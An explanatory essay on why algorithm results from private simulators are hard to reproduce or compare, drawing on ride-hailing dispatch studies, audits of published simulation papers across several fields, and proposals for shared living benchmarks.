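# Reproducibility of algorithms tested in private simulators, and what shared open benchmarks change

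## Simulators as test beds, and the ways they are closed to others

A simulator is a program that computes how a system, such as city traffic, a computer network or a robot arm, responds to decisions. Researchers use simulators to test algorithms that would be slow, expensive or dangerous to try out for real. Much of the published evidence that one method beats another at dispatching taxis, placing components on a computer chip, routing network traffic or controlling robots comes from such tests. Often the simulator is private, meaning that outsiders cannot run it, because a company owns it or because the researchers who wrote it never released it. Other groups then cannot repeat the test, and when two papers each report an improvement, outsiders cannot easily tell which method is better.

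### Why test in a simulator

A company with a thousand driverless taxis in one city needs a program to decide which car goes to which rider as requests come in. Sending the nearest car can be a mistake, because it may be the only one left in a district where twenty people are about to leave a theatre. Someone at the company who has an idea for a better rule will want to know whether it works.

Testing a bad dispatch algorithm on the street makes real riders wait longer, while testing it in a simulator only uses computing time. Grab, a ride-hailing and delivery company in Southeast Asia, built its in-house dispatch simulator, DispatchGym, for such tests. A data scientist edits a copy of the code and launches a run with one command. Mistakes in assigning cars are fairly harmless, but testing self-driving cars also raises safety concerns. *FusionPlanner* (2023), a paper on self-driving mine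 trucks, cites research estimating that a self-driving vehicle must drive billions of miles to be proven trustworthy, a distance no company could cover without simulation.

Simulators are also fast. *RideGym* (Zhao, Hu and Li, 2026) presents an open simulator, one whose code anyone may obtain, run and change. It simulates an hour of ride-sharing in Manhattan, with a thousand cars, in less than a minute. Speed matters most for reinforcement learning (RL), in which an algorithm learns good decisions by trial and error in an environment that returns a reward after each action (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2022, *A Bibliometric Analysis and Review on Reinforcement Learning for Transportation Applications*). The environment is usually a simulator, together with the rules by which the algorithm observes it, acts on it and earns rewards. Zhao and colleagues train each of their RL methods on 500 simulated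 hours, about three weeks of round-the-clock service. At the speeds they report, simulating those hours takes between 40 minutes and a little over four hours.

Simulators also make tests repeatable, because they can run the same evening twice. *Reinforcement Learning in the Wild* (Sadeghi Eshkevari, Tang and colleagues, 2022) tested a new dispatch rule live at DiDi, the Chinese ride-hailing company, by switching between the new rule and the old one every three hours for two weeks, so the two rules never faced the same riders. *OpenHail* (Schettini, Kullman and Mendoza, 2026), an open simulator of electric taxi fleets, generates the whole day's requests before the day starts and reveals each one only when its time comes, so every rule under test can face exactly the same riders at the same moments.

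### The parts of a simulated experiment

The Manhattan test by Zhao and colleagues is a good one to take apart, because its authors published the pieces.

The model of the system here consists of a street map and some assumptions about behaviour. Cars take the shortest route at an average of 35 km/h and never meet congestion. A rider who has no car after three minutes gives up.

The scenario is the fixed set of inputs. Zhao and colleagues used 1,000 four-seat cars and the 11,219 trips in New York's public records for 14 April 2026 between six and seven in the evening. The records give only the zones where each trip began and ended, so the researchers placed each endpoint at a random spot within 500 metres of the zone's centre. They also drew the number of passengers at random, from one to four. So even a scenario built from public data contains made-up details, which anyone repeating the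 test also needs.

The algorithm under test supplies the policy, the rule that picks an action in each situation. Here, the policy matches waiting riders to cars once a minute. Its score means little without a baseline, an existing method that it has to beat. One baseline here is greedy dispatch, which takes requests one at a time and sends each the nearest available car.

The scoring code calculates the results of a run, so they depend on how it defines each measure. In the evening test, greedy dispatch had a service rate of 78.4% and a completion rate of 65.1% for the same cars. The service rate is the share of requests that got a car, while the completion rate counts a request only if the car also finished the trip. If a paper reported "78% of riders served" without its scoring code, readers could not tell whether "served" meant that riders got a car or that they completed the trip.

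The last item is the seeds, the numbers that fix a program's random draws so that a run can be repeated. Without them, the scattered endpoints and passenger counts differ from run to run. Zhao and colleagues therefore average three runs and report the spread.

Papers often leave out details of their simulations. In *Reproducibility in the Control of Autonomous Mobility-on-Demand Systems*, a study of robotaxi research, Li, Alharbi and colleagues (2025) single out fleet size, which has a large effect but which researchers frequently fail to report properly. They also note that researchers sometimes prune the road map to speed up computation without mentioning it.

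### Reproduction, replication and comparability

Other people can check a result by reproducing or replicating it. Reproducing it means running the original code on the original data and getting the published result, while replicating it means reaching the same finding with different code, data or a different simulator. A rival lab that downloads RideGym and gets 78.4% for greedy dispatch has reproduced the figure. If the lab writes its own simulator of Manhattan and finds that the same new rule beats greedy dispatch, it has replicated the finding, even if none of the percentages match.

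These definitions follow Huang and Cetinkaya (2026), who warn in *Advancing reproducibility and replicability in simulation* that fields use the two words inconsistently and sometimes in contradictory ways. The Association for Computing Machinery swapped its own definitions of the two terms in 2020. Simulation specialists also use "replications" to mean several runs of one unchanged model with different seeds, which don't test whether anyone else can get the result. Li, Alharbi and colleagues use "reproducibility" for both levels and do not draw a strict line between them. A reader who meets either word in a paper therefore has to check what the researchers did.

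Huang and Cetinkaya describe three standards, drawn from earlier work on comparing models, for how closely a reproduction should match the original results. The strictest is numerical and requires identical numbers, which one can hardly expect from a simulation with random draws unless the authors publish their seeds. A looser standard requires the two sets of results to be statistically indistinguishable. The loosest requires only the same relationships, for instance that waiting times fall as the fleet grows. That might be enough for the robotaxi company if the relationship that matters is which rule performs best.

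Reproducible scores are not always comparable. Two groups' scores are comparable if the groups measured them under the same conditions. The greedy rule that served 78.4% of requests in the evening served 94.0% between ten and eleven that morning, when there were 6,863 requests. Anyone with the code can reproduce both figures. But if one lab published the morning score for its method and another lab published the evening score for a different one, readers could learn almost nothing about the methods from the gap of nearly sixteen points.

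### Ways an experiment can be closed

A company's internal simulator is the most closed kind. The 2022 DiDi study ran its new algorithm in an "internal simulation environment" fed with data from the company's daily operation. The paper describes the algorithm and the baseline in some detail, but it identifies the cities only as "City I" to "City VI" and rescales the rates at which drivers accept and riders cancel so that the lowest city is at 0 and the highest at 1. City III therefore has an answer rate of 0.00, which cannot be the real one. The paper reports the simulated results only as percentage gains over the baseline. An outsider cannot rerun the experiments and would have trouble reproducing them even roughly.

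The company can check a simulated result by trying the algorithm on the street, which outsiders cannot do. In City I, drivers' income rose 4.3% in the simulator and 2.0% in the live test, though the live test ran a limited version of the algorithm. The gap can be much larger. *ProfiLLM* (Lyu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), another DiDi study, reports a 4.02% rise in the total value of trips in simulation and 0.47% in a two-week live test in the same city. The paper attributes part of the difference to the simulator's design, in which one model both scores the possible matches and decides how they turn out, so each policy is evaluated using its own predictions. Grab says its simulator should get the direction of a change right, but the absolute values may be off. That is a reasonable goal for a company that can follow up with a live test, but outsiders have only the simulated number unless the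 company also publishes the live one.

University groups also produce closed simulators on a smaller scale, each written for one paper and never released. Li, Alharbi and colleagues say that in much robotaxi research, simulators are either poorly documented or not public. In *OpenMines*, Meng, Tian and colleagues (2024) write that most algorithms for managing fleets of mine trucks have been tested in self-written or proprietary simulators, which makes the results hard to replicate and compare. If a paper carefully describes how its simulated cars, riders and roads behave, another group can at least attempt a replication.

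Price and licence terms can keep researchers from using or inspecting a commercial simulator. For years, many robotics researchers relied on paid licences for MuJoCo, a program that computes the physics of moving bodies. A lab that paid could rerun a colleague's experiment but could not read or change the physics code. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, bought MuJoCo in 2021 and made it free, then released the source code in 2022.

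Some experiments are only partly open. The ProfiLLM paper offers code on a project page, but its simulator replays five days of DiDi's own orders in each city and starts the drivers from their actual GPS logs, so someone with all the code would still need that data. Public data can also be taken down later. DiDi released trip data from Shenzhen for a contest in 2016, and many robotaxi papers used it, but according to Li, Alharbi and colleagues, it was no longer on the original website by 2025.

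Open code can also depend on a component that outsiders cannot inspect. The ProfiLLM simulator gets its estimate of how long each pickup will take from DiDi's own live routing service. The best-known example is Circuit Training, Google's published code for chip placement, which used a compiled program without source code for part of its scoring. That program became one of the points in a long dispute over whether outsiders could reproduce the results. Others can rerun the test with such a program, but they cannot see how it calculates a score or fix it if it is wrong.

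### Why authors keep them closed

Some reasons for keeping simulators closed are strong. The simulator in the ProfiLLM study uses the same matching algorithm as DiDi's live dispatcher and the same scoring formula, with the weights the company tuned for it, so publishing it would come close to publishing the dispatcher. The logs show where particular people went and when, which raises privacy and often legal problems. New York avoids this by reporting only zones, which is why the Manhattan test uses randomly scattered endpoints. Huang and Cetinkaya add military work, critical infrastructure and sensitive medical topics, where non-disclosure agreements or regulations can forbid release.

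Other reasons for not sharing are more ordinary. Huang and Cetinkaya cite a survey of 87 people by Riehl and colleagues, in which the main constraints included time, legal issues, doubts about quality and a lack of confidence in sharing the material in its current state. To make code usable by others, researchers have to record software versions, settings, data preparation and every step of the analysis, and they get little in return. Riehl and colleagues also found no significant difference in citations between simulation studies that came with a code repository and those that did not.

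Huang and Cetinkaya report the objections of Chris Drummond, who holds that demanding open code rests on a narrow idea of how science works and gives reviewers extra work. He has a point about reviewers, who are mostly unpaid. But his case against requiring open code seems stronger for findings that others can check by measuring the same thing again in the world. Others can't check a 4% gain in a private simulator this way, because the gain exists only in that simulator.

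Finally, many researchers write their own simulator because no public one does what they need. In 2023, *FusionPlanner* reported no known simulator designed for open-pit mines and introduced one. Zhao and colleagues compared ten earlier ride-sharing simulators in 2026 and wrote RideGym after concluding that none would do as a standard test for dispatch algorithms, because some cut the city into a grid instead of using real streets and most were tied to one particular algorithm. Two months later, Schettini and colleagues reviewed the available simulators, including RideGym, and released another because they needed cars that run down their batteries and queue for chargers.

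## Why scores from different private simulators cannot be compared

Suppose a team in Lyon tests its dispatch rule in its own private simulator and reports that it serves 12% more riders than greedy dispatch. A team in Osaka tests a different rule in its own simulator and reports 20% more riders than greedy dispatch. These results don't show that the Osaka rule is better, even though both teams used the same baseline, and even if both were careful and honest.

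### What a score depends on

A score depends on the algorithm, but also on the simulator, the scenario, the scoring code and the effort that went into tuning, which means adjusting a method's settings until it performs well. To find out which algorithm is better, someone has to change the algorithm and hold the other four fixed. Lyon and Osaka differ in all five, so the gap of eight points could come from any of them. A reader of both papers knows only half of what the comparison needs:

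| | Lyon's rule | Osaka's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Gain over greedy in Lyon's simulator | 12% | unknown |
| Gain over greedy in Osaka's simulator | unknown | 20% |

Suppose Osaka's rule would gain 8% in Lyon's simulator and Lyon's rule would gain 25% in Osaka's. Lyon's rule would then be better in both. If the gains were 15% and 10% instead, Osaka's rule would be better in both. If they were 5% and 10%, each rule would be better in its own simulator, and the better choice would depend on the kind of city. The published figures are the same in all three cases, so they can't show which rule is better. Statisticians call such a ranking unidentified. More evidence of the same kind, such as a longer run of Osaka's rule in Osaka's simulator, wouldn't help.

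Dividing each score by greedy's score in the same simulator does not make results from different simulators comparable, because the room for improvement over greedy also varies. In the Manhattan tests by Zhao and colleagues, greedy dispatch left far fewer riders without a car in the morning than in the evening, so a dispatcher that served everybody would gain only 6.4% over greedy in the morning but 27.6% in the evening. A 12% gain would be impossible in the morning but might be unremarkable in the evening.

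Two baselines with the same name can also be different programs. *Explaining the optimistic performance evaluation of newly proposed methods* (Nießl, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) examines two papers that both compared a new method for analysing gene activity with edgeR, a widely used program. One team ran a standard version. The other used three versions in different parts of its study, only one of which would normally count as edgeR. "Greedy dispatch" can vary in a similar way, since the nearest car could be the one with the shortest distance or the shortest drive.

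Scores also depend on what a simulator assumes about riders. Li and colleagues describe a family of robotaxi models that treat each pick-up point as a queue. These models commonly assume that a passenger who gets no car leaves immediately, whereas passengers in the Manhattan tests leave after three minutes. A rule that holds requests for a minute to find better matches could do well if riders are patient, but it would lose passengers in the queueing models. Li and colleagues conclude that a solution is meaningful only in the context of its assumptions.

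### An example with congestion

Some simulators, RideGym among them, let cars drive at a fixed average speed however many are on the road. Others slow traffic down as roads fill up. Transport planners often use this formula for the effect:

t = t₀ (1 + 0.15 (x/c)⁴)

Here t is the driving time, t₀ the time on an empty road, x the number of cars that use the road in an hour and c its capacity. In a made-up example, a road takes 10 minutes to drive when empty, has a capacity of 1,000 cars an hour and already carries 900 other cars an hour. Policy A adds 100 robotaxis, and riders wait 5 minutes for one. Policy B adds 400, so there is usually one nearby, and riders wait 3 minutes.

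| Minutes per rider | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 5 | 3 |
| Drive, fixed travel time | 10 | 10 |
| Total, fixed travel time | 15 | 13 |
| Drive, with congestion | 11.5 | 14.3 |
| Total, with congestion | 16.5 | 17.3 |

Policy B beats policy A by two minutes if travel times are fixed, but loses by 0.8 minutes if cars slow each other down. Neither simulator has a bug. If one team published B's 13 minutes from the simple simulator and another published A's 16.5 minutes from the congested one, a reader would choose B, although B loses on any road where congestion follows the formula with these numbers.

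Two simulators that both include congestion can still rank the policies differently. With a road capacity of 1,100 instead of 1,000, B wins again, by 15.9 minutes to 16.0, so a 10% change in one assumption reverses the ranking. The ranking also depends on whose travel time is counted. At the higher capacity, the 900 other drivers each take 1.9 minutes longer under B than under A, so a team that scores only its riders would pick B, and a team that counts everyone on the road would pick A.

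### Testing rivals in one's own simulator

Osaka's team could write its own version of Lyon's rule and run both rules in Osaka's simulator. Papers that introduce a method usually include this kind of comparison. Because the simulator, scenario and scoring are the same for both rules, it shows which one scores better in that simulator. But one team now designs the test, picks the scenarios, and tunes both its own method and the rival.

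Choosing which scenario to report can make a rule look better than its rival when it isn't. Suppose the two rules are equally good on average over all the scenarios that Osaka might try, so that the measured difference between them in any single scenario is only noise. If Osaka tries one scenario and reports it, the expected gain is 0. If Osaka tries several and reports the one where its own rule looks best, the expected gain is the average size of the largest of several noise values. For noise that follows a bell curve, that is about 1.16 standard deviations with 5 scenarios and 1.54 with 10. If the standard deviation is 3 percentage points, the best of ten scenarios will show an average gain of 4.6 points.

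Running both rules with more seeds, or on the same simulated riders, would reduce the part of this noise that comes from random draws, but not the part that comes from real differences between scenarios. For example, a rule that happens to suit rainy evenings would have a reproducible gain, but only in that scenario. Even on public benchmarks, the choice of tests can decide which method ranks first. Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, compared two well-known RL methods, DQN and Rainbow, on different subsets of a standard collection of Atari games and found that the ranking could change dramatically with the subset.

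The same arithmetic applies to tuning. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) study the practice of trying many prompts for a language model and reporting the score of the best one. They call the result a winner's curse, because the best prompt's score on the questions used to select it may not match what the same search would achieve on fresh questions. In their experiments, the reported score could be optimistic enough to change the decision about which system to use. They recommend choosing the prompt on one set of questions and scoring it on another. The owners of a private simulator can similarly test on new scenarios generated after tuning, but outsiders could not check that they had done so.

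Authors also tend to put less work into rival methods than into their own. The statistician Bradley Efron wrote that it is easy to cheat inadvertently by neglecting "the dull old standard". Castro recounts that the inventors of SimPLe, an RL method, reported that it beat Rainbow when both had only about two hours of play to learn from. Other researchers then tuned Rainbow for that short training, and it was significantly stronger.

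Researchers can tune one method far more than the method they compare it with. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026) audits the literature on SMOTE, a technique from 2002 that helps a program recognise rare cases by creating artificial examples of them. The inventors of one variant picked its settings from 294 configurations but tried only 2 for SMOTE. If all those configurations were equally good and their scores independent, the search alone would put the variant about 2.3 standard deviations ahead. Configurations of the same method resemble each other, so the real advantage was probably smaller, but the method with the larger search still benefits.

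Pawel, Kook and Reeve (2022), in *Pitfalls and Potentials in Simulation Studies*, showed that researchers who design their own test can make a method look better than it is. They invented a prediction method, AINET, by adding a weighting step to an established method called the elastic net, with no reason to expect any improvement. They wrote down their simulation plan in advance, ran it and found that AINET performed virtually the same as the elastic net. They then cheated to make AINET look like an advance. They changed the simulated data until it beat some rivals in some conditions, dropped the elastic net from the comparison and reported only a favourable selection of results.

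A reader of the final version could hardly have noticed the changes. Researchers often have good reasons to add a more realistic condition, leave out a redundant competing method or shorten a table, so Pawel and colleagues think honest researchers can do these things without realising it.

Finally, a simulator can contain an error that determines which method scores best. *When bad adjustment looks good* (Karim, 2026) examined Plasmode 0.1.0, a package that builds artificial patients from real medical records. Researchers use such data to test methods that correct for differences between treated and untreated patients, such as when doctors give a drug mostly to the very ill. A sorting error gave nearly every simulated patient another patient's probability of treatment. In one test cohort, this erased the differences that the methods were supposed to correct.

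Karim found an error in the package by reading its source code. The package gives no warning of it. He ran five estimates of the treatment's effect, deliberately leaving half the patient characteristics out of two of them. With the error in place, all five looked about equally accurate. After he corrected it, those two were off by 0.10 to 0.11 in the estimated difference in risk, while the two sound ones were off by less than 0.01. He did not check whether published studies had used the faulty part of the package. Outsiders could not look for this kind of error in a private simulator.

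### How much better new methods look in their own papers

Researchers in statistics and bioinformatics have tried to measure this effect. *A Plea for Neutral Comparison Studies in Computational Sciences* (Boulesteix, Lauer and Eugster, 2013) surveyed 55 papers on classification methods from seven leading journals. Of these, 43 introduced a new method, and none concluded that it was worse than the existing ones. The other 12 compared only existing methods, and 5 of them named no clear winner. This proves little by itself, because researchers seldom publish their failures, and new methods should usually be better if a field is making progress.

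Buchka, Hapfelmeier and colleagues (2021), in *On the optimistic performance evaluation of newly introduced bioinformatic methods*, found a way to separate real improvements in new methods from optimistic evaluation. They looked at pairs of methods for cleaning the raw data from a chip that measures chemical marks on DNA. For each pair, they checked how the newer method did against the older one in the paper that introduced it, and then in later papers by people who had invented neither.

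Newer methods won 18 of 19 comparisons (94.7%) in their inventors' papers, but only 64.3% of 77 later comparisons. Counting each part of a paper separately gives 83.2% and 61.2%. A method that is no better than its rival should win half the time, so by either count, the newer methods' lead in later comparisons was only about a third as large. They seem to be better on average, but by much less than their inventors' papers suggest.

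This is the most direct evidence on the question, but it has limits. Buchka and colleagues did not search the literature systematically, and the person who extracted the results knew which papers were neutral. They also counted wins regardless of size, and could not calculate confidence intervals because many comparisons came from the same papers.

The SMOTE literature shows a similar pattern. Of 69 studies that proposed a method, 68 reported it as the best overall, and the exception was the only one with a plan registered in advance. New methods beat SMOTE in 79.0% of the published comparisons that had a winner. But in a 2019 benchmark that Intharah and colleagues also describe, Kovács ran 85 such methods on 104 data sets, and the best method for each type of classifier beat plain SMOTE by only 0.003 to 0.009 on a common accuracy scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfection scores 1. The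 published wins also can't be combined into a ranking, because a method that leads in one study scores below the newly proposed one in every later study that includes it.

Nießl and colleagues made the kind of cross-comparison that is missing for Lyon and Osaka. They tested two methods for finding genes that are more active in one group of samples than in another, running each on the simulated data designed by the other's inventors. SFMEB had ranked first in 13 of its own 15 settings, but it did worse than every rival in 17 of the other team's 24. MBCdeg2 did worse than all its rivals in 10 of SFMEB's 15 settings. They repeated the swap with two methods for sorting cancers into subtypes, using real patient data. One did much worse on the other's test, while the other, NEMO, still came first.

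The choice of data affected the results far more than the choice of competing methods or measures. Nießl and colleagues point out that people are better at running their own method and at choosing the kind of data it was meant for, and they do not accuse anyone of rigging a test. NEMO's results may have held up because its inventors used a test design from an earlier comparison study that did not include NEMO, but this explanation is tentative because it rests on only four methods.

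The swap was possible because all four teams had published their data and code that still ran. Most of the papers that Nießl and colleagues considered did not meet this requirement, and the researchers stopped searching once they had two for each task. Nobody can make the same swap between two private simulators, so nobody knows whether the results in dispatch papers are more or less optimistic than those in papers on DNA chips.

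### Living benchmarks

*Living Synthetic Benchmarks* (Bartoš, Pawel and Siepe, 2026) proposes that methods and the tests for them be designed by different people, and gives an example of what goes wrong under the present system. One team introduces method B and compares it with an older method A on two kinds of simulated data. The next team introduces method C and compares it with A on only one of those kinds, leaving out B. Both B and C may beat A, but the two studies don't show how B and C compare.

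Under the proposal, researchers in a field would first gather the existing methods, simulated data sets and performance measures, and score every method on every data set. Anyone who invents a method would then run it on the existing tests and add the results to a public record. Anyone who thinks the tests miss something important could contribute a new kind of simulated data and run the existing methods on it. The collection would grow and drop outdated parts, which is why it is called living. Inventors would no longer have to write their own versions of rival methods, because those methods' results would already be in the record.

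Bartoš and colleagues built a prototype benchmark for methods that correct for publication bias, the tendency of journals to favour striking results. They list 25 major simulation studies on the subject since 1984, which overlapped so little in data and methods that readers could rarely compare them. The prototype combines simulated data from four of these studies. One recent method, p-uniform*, performed about as well as similar methods on two of the four sets and erratically on the other two. If its inventors had tested it only on the first two sets, readers would have seen no sign of the problem.

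The people who run a living benchmark may have conflicts of interest. Bartoš discloses that he is an inventor of one of the methods in the prototype, although other researchers designed all of the simulated data. Inventors could also tailor their methods to the overall ranking. Bartoš and colleagues would still let authors use their own simulations to show that a new idea works at all, but would use the shared benchmark for stronger claims.

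The scheme requires the simulated data to be open to everyone, but it lets people with a licence for a proprietary method run that method and upload the results. By the same logic, a taxi company could enter a secret dispatch rule in an open benchmark, but it could not use its secret simulator as one of the tests.

### The case for custom simulators

The best argument for custom simulators is that a new question may need a new model. OpenHail, for instance, could not have studied charging on a shared benchmark without batteries. Researchers who tested only on existing benchmarks would probably neglect problems that those benchmarks leave out.

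Differences between models also matter less for some questions than for others. Li and colleagues cite research on large road networks which found that simulating individual vehicles, rather than treating traffic as a continuous flow, makes only a marginal difference to system-wide results. That is reassuring for someone studying how a robotaxi fleet affects a whole city, but less so for someone choosing between two dispatch rules that differ by a few per cent.

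Lyu and colleagues also argue that simulators like theirs exaggerate the size of a gain but correctly predict its direction and the ranking of methods. If so, a company can use its simulator to choose among its own ideas. In their live test, the new system beat the old one, which supports the claim about direction. But the test compared only two systems, so it can't show whether the simulator ranks several candidates correctly.

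Even if the claim is true of every simulator, Lyon's and Osaka's scores still can't be compared, because simulators may exaggerate by different amounts. Measured against DiDi's live tests, the 2026 simulator of Lyu and colleagues exaggerated by a factor of about 8.6 and DiDi's 2022 simulator by a factor of about 2.2, although the two tests differed in what they measured and in how fully they ran the algorithm. If Lyon's simulator exaggerates as much as the 2022 one and Osaka's as much as the 2026 one, Lyon's 12% would be about 5.6% on the street, and Osaka's 20% about 2.3%.

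## Audits of published simulation papers

The extent of this problem depends on how many authors keep their simulators private, which researchers have tried to count. They read the simulation papers from a conference or a set of journals and check each one against a list of questions, such as whether the authors named their simulator, described the scenario or released the code.

### Wireless networks

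A mobile ad hoc network is a group of wireless devices that pass messages from one to the next without fixed masts or routers. Each device follows a protocol, a set of rules for where to send a message next, and researchers mostly compare protocols in simulators.

In *MANET Simulation Studies*, Kurkowski, Camp and Colagrosso reviewed all 151 full papers from the first six years (2000 to 2005) of MobiHoc, a leading conference in the field. They assessed whether another researcher could repeat each study, whether its scenarios were varied and really tested the protocol, and whether its statistics were sound. One person read every paper without relying on keyword searches, a second checked some of the answers for every paper, and a third corrected the few inconsistencies.

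Of the 151 papers, 114 used simulation. None of the 114 stated that the code was available, and 34 did not name the simulator. Among the 80 that did, 35 used NS-2, a public network simulator, and 22 used one that the authors had built or customised. Between 19% and 49% of the 114 papers therefore used a self-built or customised simulator, depending on how many of the 34 unnamed simulators were of that kind.

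Naming a public simulator was not enough to let others repeat a study, because results can depend on the version. Only 7 of the 58 papers that used a public simulator stated the version. NS-2 had 538 settings with default values in one version and 674 in a later one. Three of the twelve wireless examples that came with NS-2 did not set the transmission range, so anyone who built on them relied on the default and would get different results if a new version changed it. After Kurkowski and colleagues upgraded their compiler, one of their own protocols handled broadcasts differently and its performance changed.

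The scenarios were as hard to compare as the simulators, even when papers reported the basic details. Only 48 of the 109 papers that tested protocols gave the number of devices, the size of the area and the transmission range. Those 48 papers described 61 scenarios, of which only two matched, each with 100 devices in a square kilometre and a range of 100 metres. The others had between 10 and 30,000 devices, in square areas from 25 metres to 5 kilometres wide.

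Some scenarios barely tested the protocol. One spread 36 devices over a square 3 kilometres wide but gave each a range of more than a kilometre. Messages needed only 1.67 hops on average, so most reached the recipient directly or through one other device. That leaves a routing protocol little to do, and readers can notice this only if the paper reports the number of devices, the area and the range.

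Kurkowski and colleagues compared their results with an earlier survey of about 2,200 papers on networks of all kinds. About 30% of the papers in that survey named the random number generator, the part of the program that produces the random draws, but none of the 114 MobiHoc papers did. In the earlier survey, 77% of papers did not state whether the simulation covered a fixed period, such as one evening, or was meant to show long-run behaviour, compared with 58% of the MobiHoc papers. Kurkowski and colleagues concluded that practice had not improved and had partly got worse. However, the second comparison suggests some improvement, and the two surveys covered different kinds of papers.

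A follow-up audit of the same conference, *MANET Protocol Simulations Considered Harmful* (Hiranandani, Obraczka and Garcia-Luna-Aceves, 2013), allows a fairer comparison over time. It covers the 159 MobiHoc papers from 2006 to 2010, of which 105 used simulation. Only 47 of the 105 (45%) named the simulator, compared with 70% in the earlier period. The share that gave the transmission range fell from 57% to 35%, although the share that gave the number of devices rose from 57% to 63%. Five papers stated the simulator's version. The drop in named simulators is too large to be chance, but different people read the papers in each audit and may have judged borderline cases differently.

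Of the 47 papers that named their simulator, 13 used a custom-built one and 13 used NS-2. The other 58 papers did not name theirs, so the share of custom simulators across all 105 could be anywhere from 12% to 68%.

Hiranandani and colleagues also found that only 5 of the 39 papers that reported several runs mentioned changing the random seed. NS-2 uses the seed 12345 unless the user changes it, so a researcher who runs a scenario ten times without changing the seed gets the same result ten times. Some authors said they had no space for such details, and Hiranandani and colleagues suggested linking to a web page instead. They also wanted the field to adopt shared benchmark scenarios and a public store of results, so that authors could use one another's scores without rebuilding the experiments.

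### Storage

Research on solid-state drives (SSDs), which store data on chips instead of spinning disks, is a useful test because researchers in the field mostly share simulators. Manufacturers keep the drives' controllers and internal software secret, so researchers often simulate a drive to try out a new way of managing it. An SSD simulator runs on an ordinary computer, which should make experiments easy to reproduce.

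Sinurat, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *STORREP*, examined 193 such papers from 2010 to 2020. They checked whether each paper had a public artifact (the code, settings and scripts behind the experiment) and whether that artifact compiled, ran, automated the whole process with a script, produced results that agreed with the paper, and came packaged with the software it needed. Thirteen papers (6.7%) had a public artifact. Five of these compiled, two ran, and one produced results similar to the published ones. Only that paper met all six criteria.

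All 193 papers used one of seven named simulators, and 90 used FlashSim. Only 3 of those 90 had anything to download. Using a shared simulator therefore doesn't make an experiment open if researchers don't publish their own changes, settings and scripts.

Unlike most auditors, Sinurat and colleagues tried to run the code they found. Some of it was probably years old by then, so part of it may have worked when it was published. The 180 papers without a public artifact are stronger evidence of poor reproducibility, since age alone is unlikely to explain why so few authors made anything available to download.

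### Transport

Riehl, Kouvelas and Makridis (2025), in *Revisiting reproducibility in transportation simulation studies*, analysed more than 11,000 simulation studies and 672 repositories (online folders of code or data). They report that fewer than 2% of the studies shared supplementary material, mostly in repositories of mediocre quality. Huang and Cetinkaya, describing the same work, say about 5% of the studies had some form of repository, which is close to 672 divided by the number of studies.

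The gap between 2% and 5% may come from what counts as sharing. Riehl and colleagues found repositories by searching the text for keywords and links. Ji, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the State of Open Science in Transportation Using Large Language Models*, point out that such a search also picks up links to other people's repositories, such as a benchmark the paper used.

Ji and colleagues used a language model to read the full text of 10,724 articles published in the *Transportation Research* family of journals between 2019 and 2024. As a check, two people independently read 96 of the articles. The model and both people agreed on whether the code was public for 97% of those papers, and the model agreed with each person more often than the two people agreed with each other. The check is weaker than it sounds because very few papers share code. One person counted eight among the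 96, and the other counted five.

Of the 10,480 articles that involved calculations, 528 (5%) shared their code and 4% shared a data repository. These articles include studies without any simulator, such as analyses of travel surveys, so the figures do not directly measure sharing among studies that use private simulators. The rate varied widely by topic. It was about 15% in data-driven modelling, where authors may have picked up the habits of machine learning, about 7% in work on electric vehicles and ride-sharing, and below 1% in work on supply chains. Ji and colleagues suggest that papers on traffic flow and emissions share less partly because their authors rely on simulations that are hard to share or depend on closed tools.

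About another 28% of the articles cited public data but shared no repository of their own. Other researchers can still lack what they need to reproduce such work, as with the made-up details in the Manhattan test. Ji and colleagues give the example of studies that process public recordings of vehicle movements without releasing the processed data.

Code sharing is becoming more common in these journals. In a statistical model that controls for topic, journal and region, the odds that a paper comes with code rise by about 20% each year. If 3% of papers shared code in 2019, that pace would bring the rate to about 7% in 2024. Authors do not seem to gain much from sharing, though. Ji and colleagues found that papers with code were neither cited significantly more often nor accepted significantly faster, which agrees with Riehl and colleagues' finding on citations.

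### Health, genetics and statistics

Huang and Cetinkaya describe an audit by Jalali and colleagues of 1,613 articles in health policy and epidemiology that used simulation as a core method. Almost half did not report the details of the model. Jalali and colleagues then read 100 of the articles closely and scored them on 26 criteria. More than 80% of the articles satisfied 7 of the criteria, but compliance with the other 19 was lower. About 2% provided the code and discussed reproducibility.

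Sharing rates are higher for infectious disease models, but estimates differ. *A meta-epidemiological assessment of transparency indicators of infectious disease models* reports a text-mining search of 1,338 articles for phrases that indicate sharing. Less than a quarter of the articles shared code or data, and 14% shared both. The researchers found no major difference between 2019 and 2021, even though governments came to rely on such models during the COVID-19 pandemic.

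*Inter-rater reliability of the infectious disease modeling reproducibility checklist* reports that over 70% of the COVID-19 modeling papers scored with the checklist provided their data, whereas the text-mining program had found 24.8%. The research team suspects that the program missed some shared data. The two studies also sampled different papers, so the method of counting probably explains only part of the gap. For comparing simulators, the more relevant finding is that the papers shared data more often than model code.

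In genetics, *On the application, reporting, and sharing of in silico simulations* covers 423 simulation articles from five journals. Of these, 82 (19.4%) provided source code and 49 (11.6%) provided the simulated data. Almost half of the simulation articles in *Evolution* came with code (47 articles), compared with about 11% in the other four journals. A field's average can therefore depend heavily on which journals an auditor picks.

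The highest rate of code sharing comes from research on statistical methods. *Handling Missingness, Failures, and Non-Convergence in Simulation Studies* (2024) reports that code was available for 225 of 482 simulation studies (47%), and that earlier reviews in psychology and biostatistics found similar rates. Statisticians usually generate all their data with a short program, so they have no customer records to protect and no large simulator to document. That may explain much of the difference from transport, though no audit has tested it.

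### Robotaxis and ride-hailing

*A review on reinforcement learning methods for mobility on demand systems* (Chouaki, Hörl and Puchinger, 2025) covers 14 papers that used RL to assign cars to riders, to move empty cars to where riders will need them, or both. Only one, by Gammelli and colleagues in 2021, came with a public repository from which others could reproduce the results. Seven papers used in-house simulators, four used a simplified grid, one used DiDi's internal platform, and two used the open traffic simulators MATSim and SUMO.

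Six of the 14 papers tested their methods on Manhattan taxi trips, but their results are hard to compare because three used self-built simulators, two used grids and one used SUMO. Goals also differed across the 14 papers. One method was rewarded for keeping few customers waiting and another for raising the operator's profit. Some papers left out details needed for replication, such as the size of the road network or how the waiting time saved by a car was computed.

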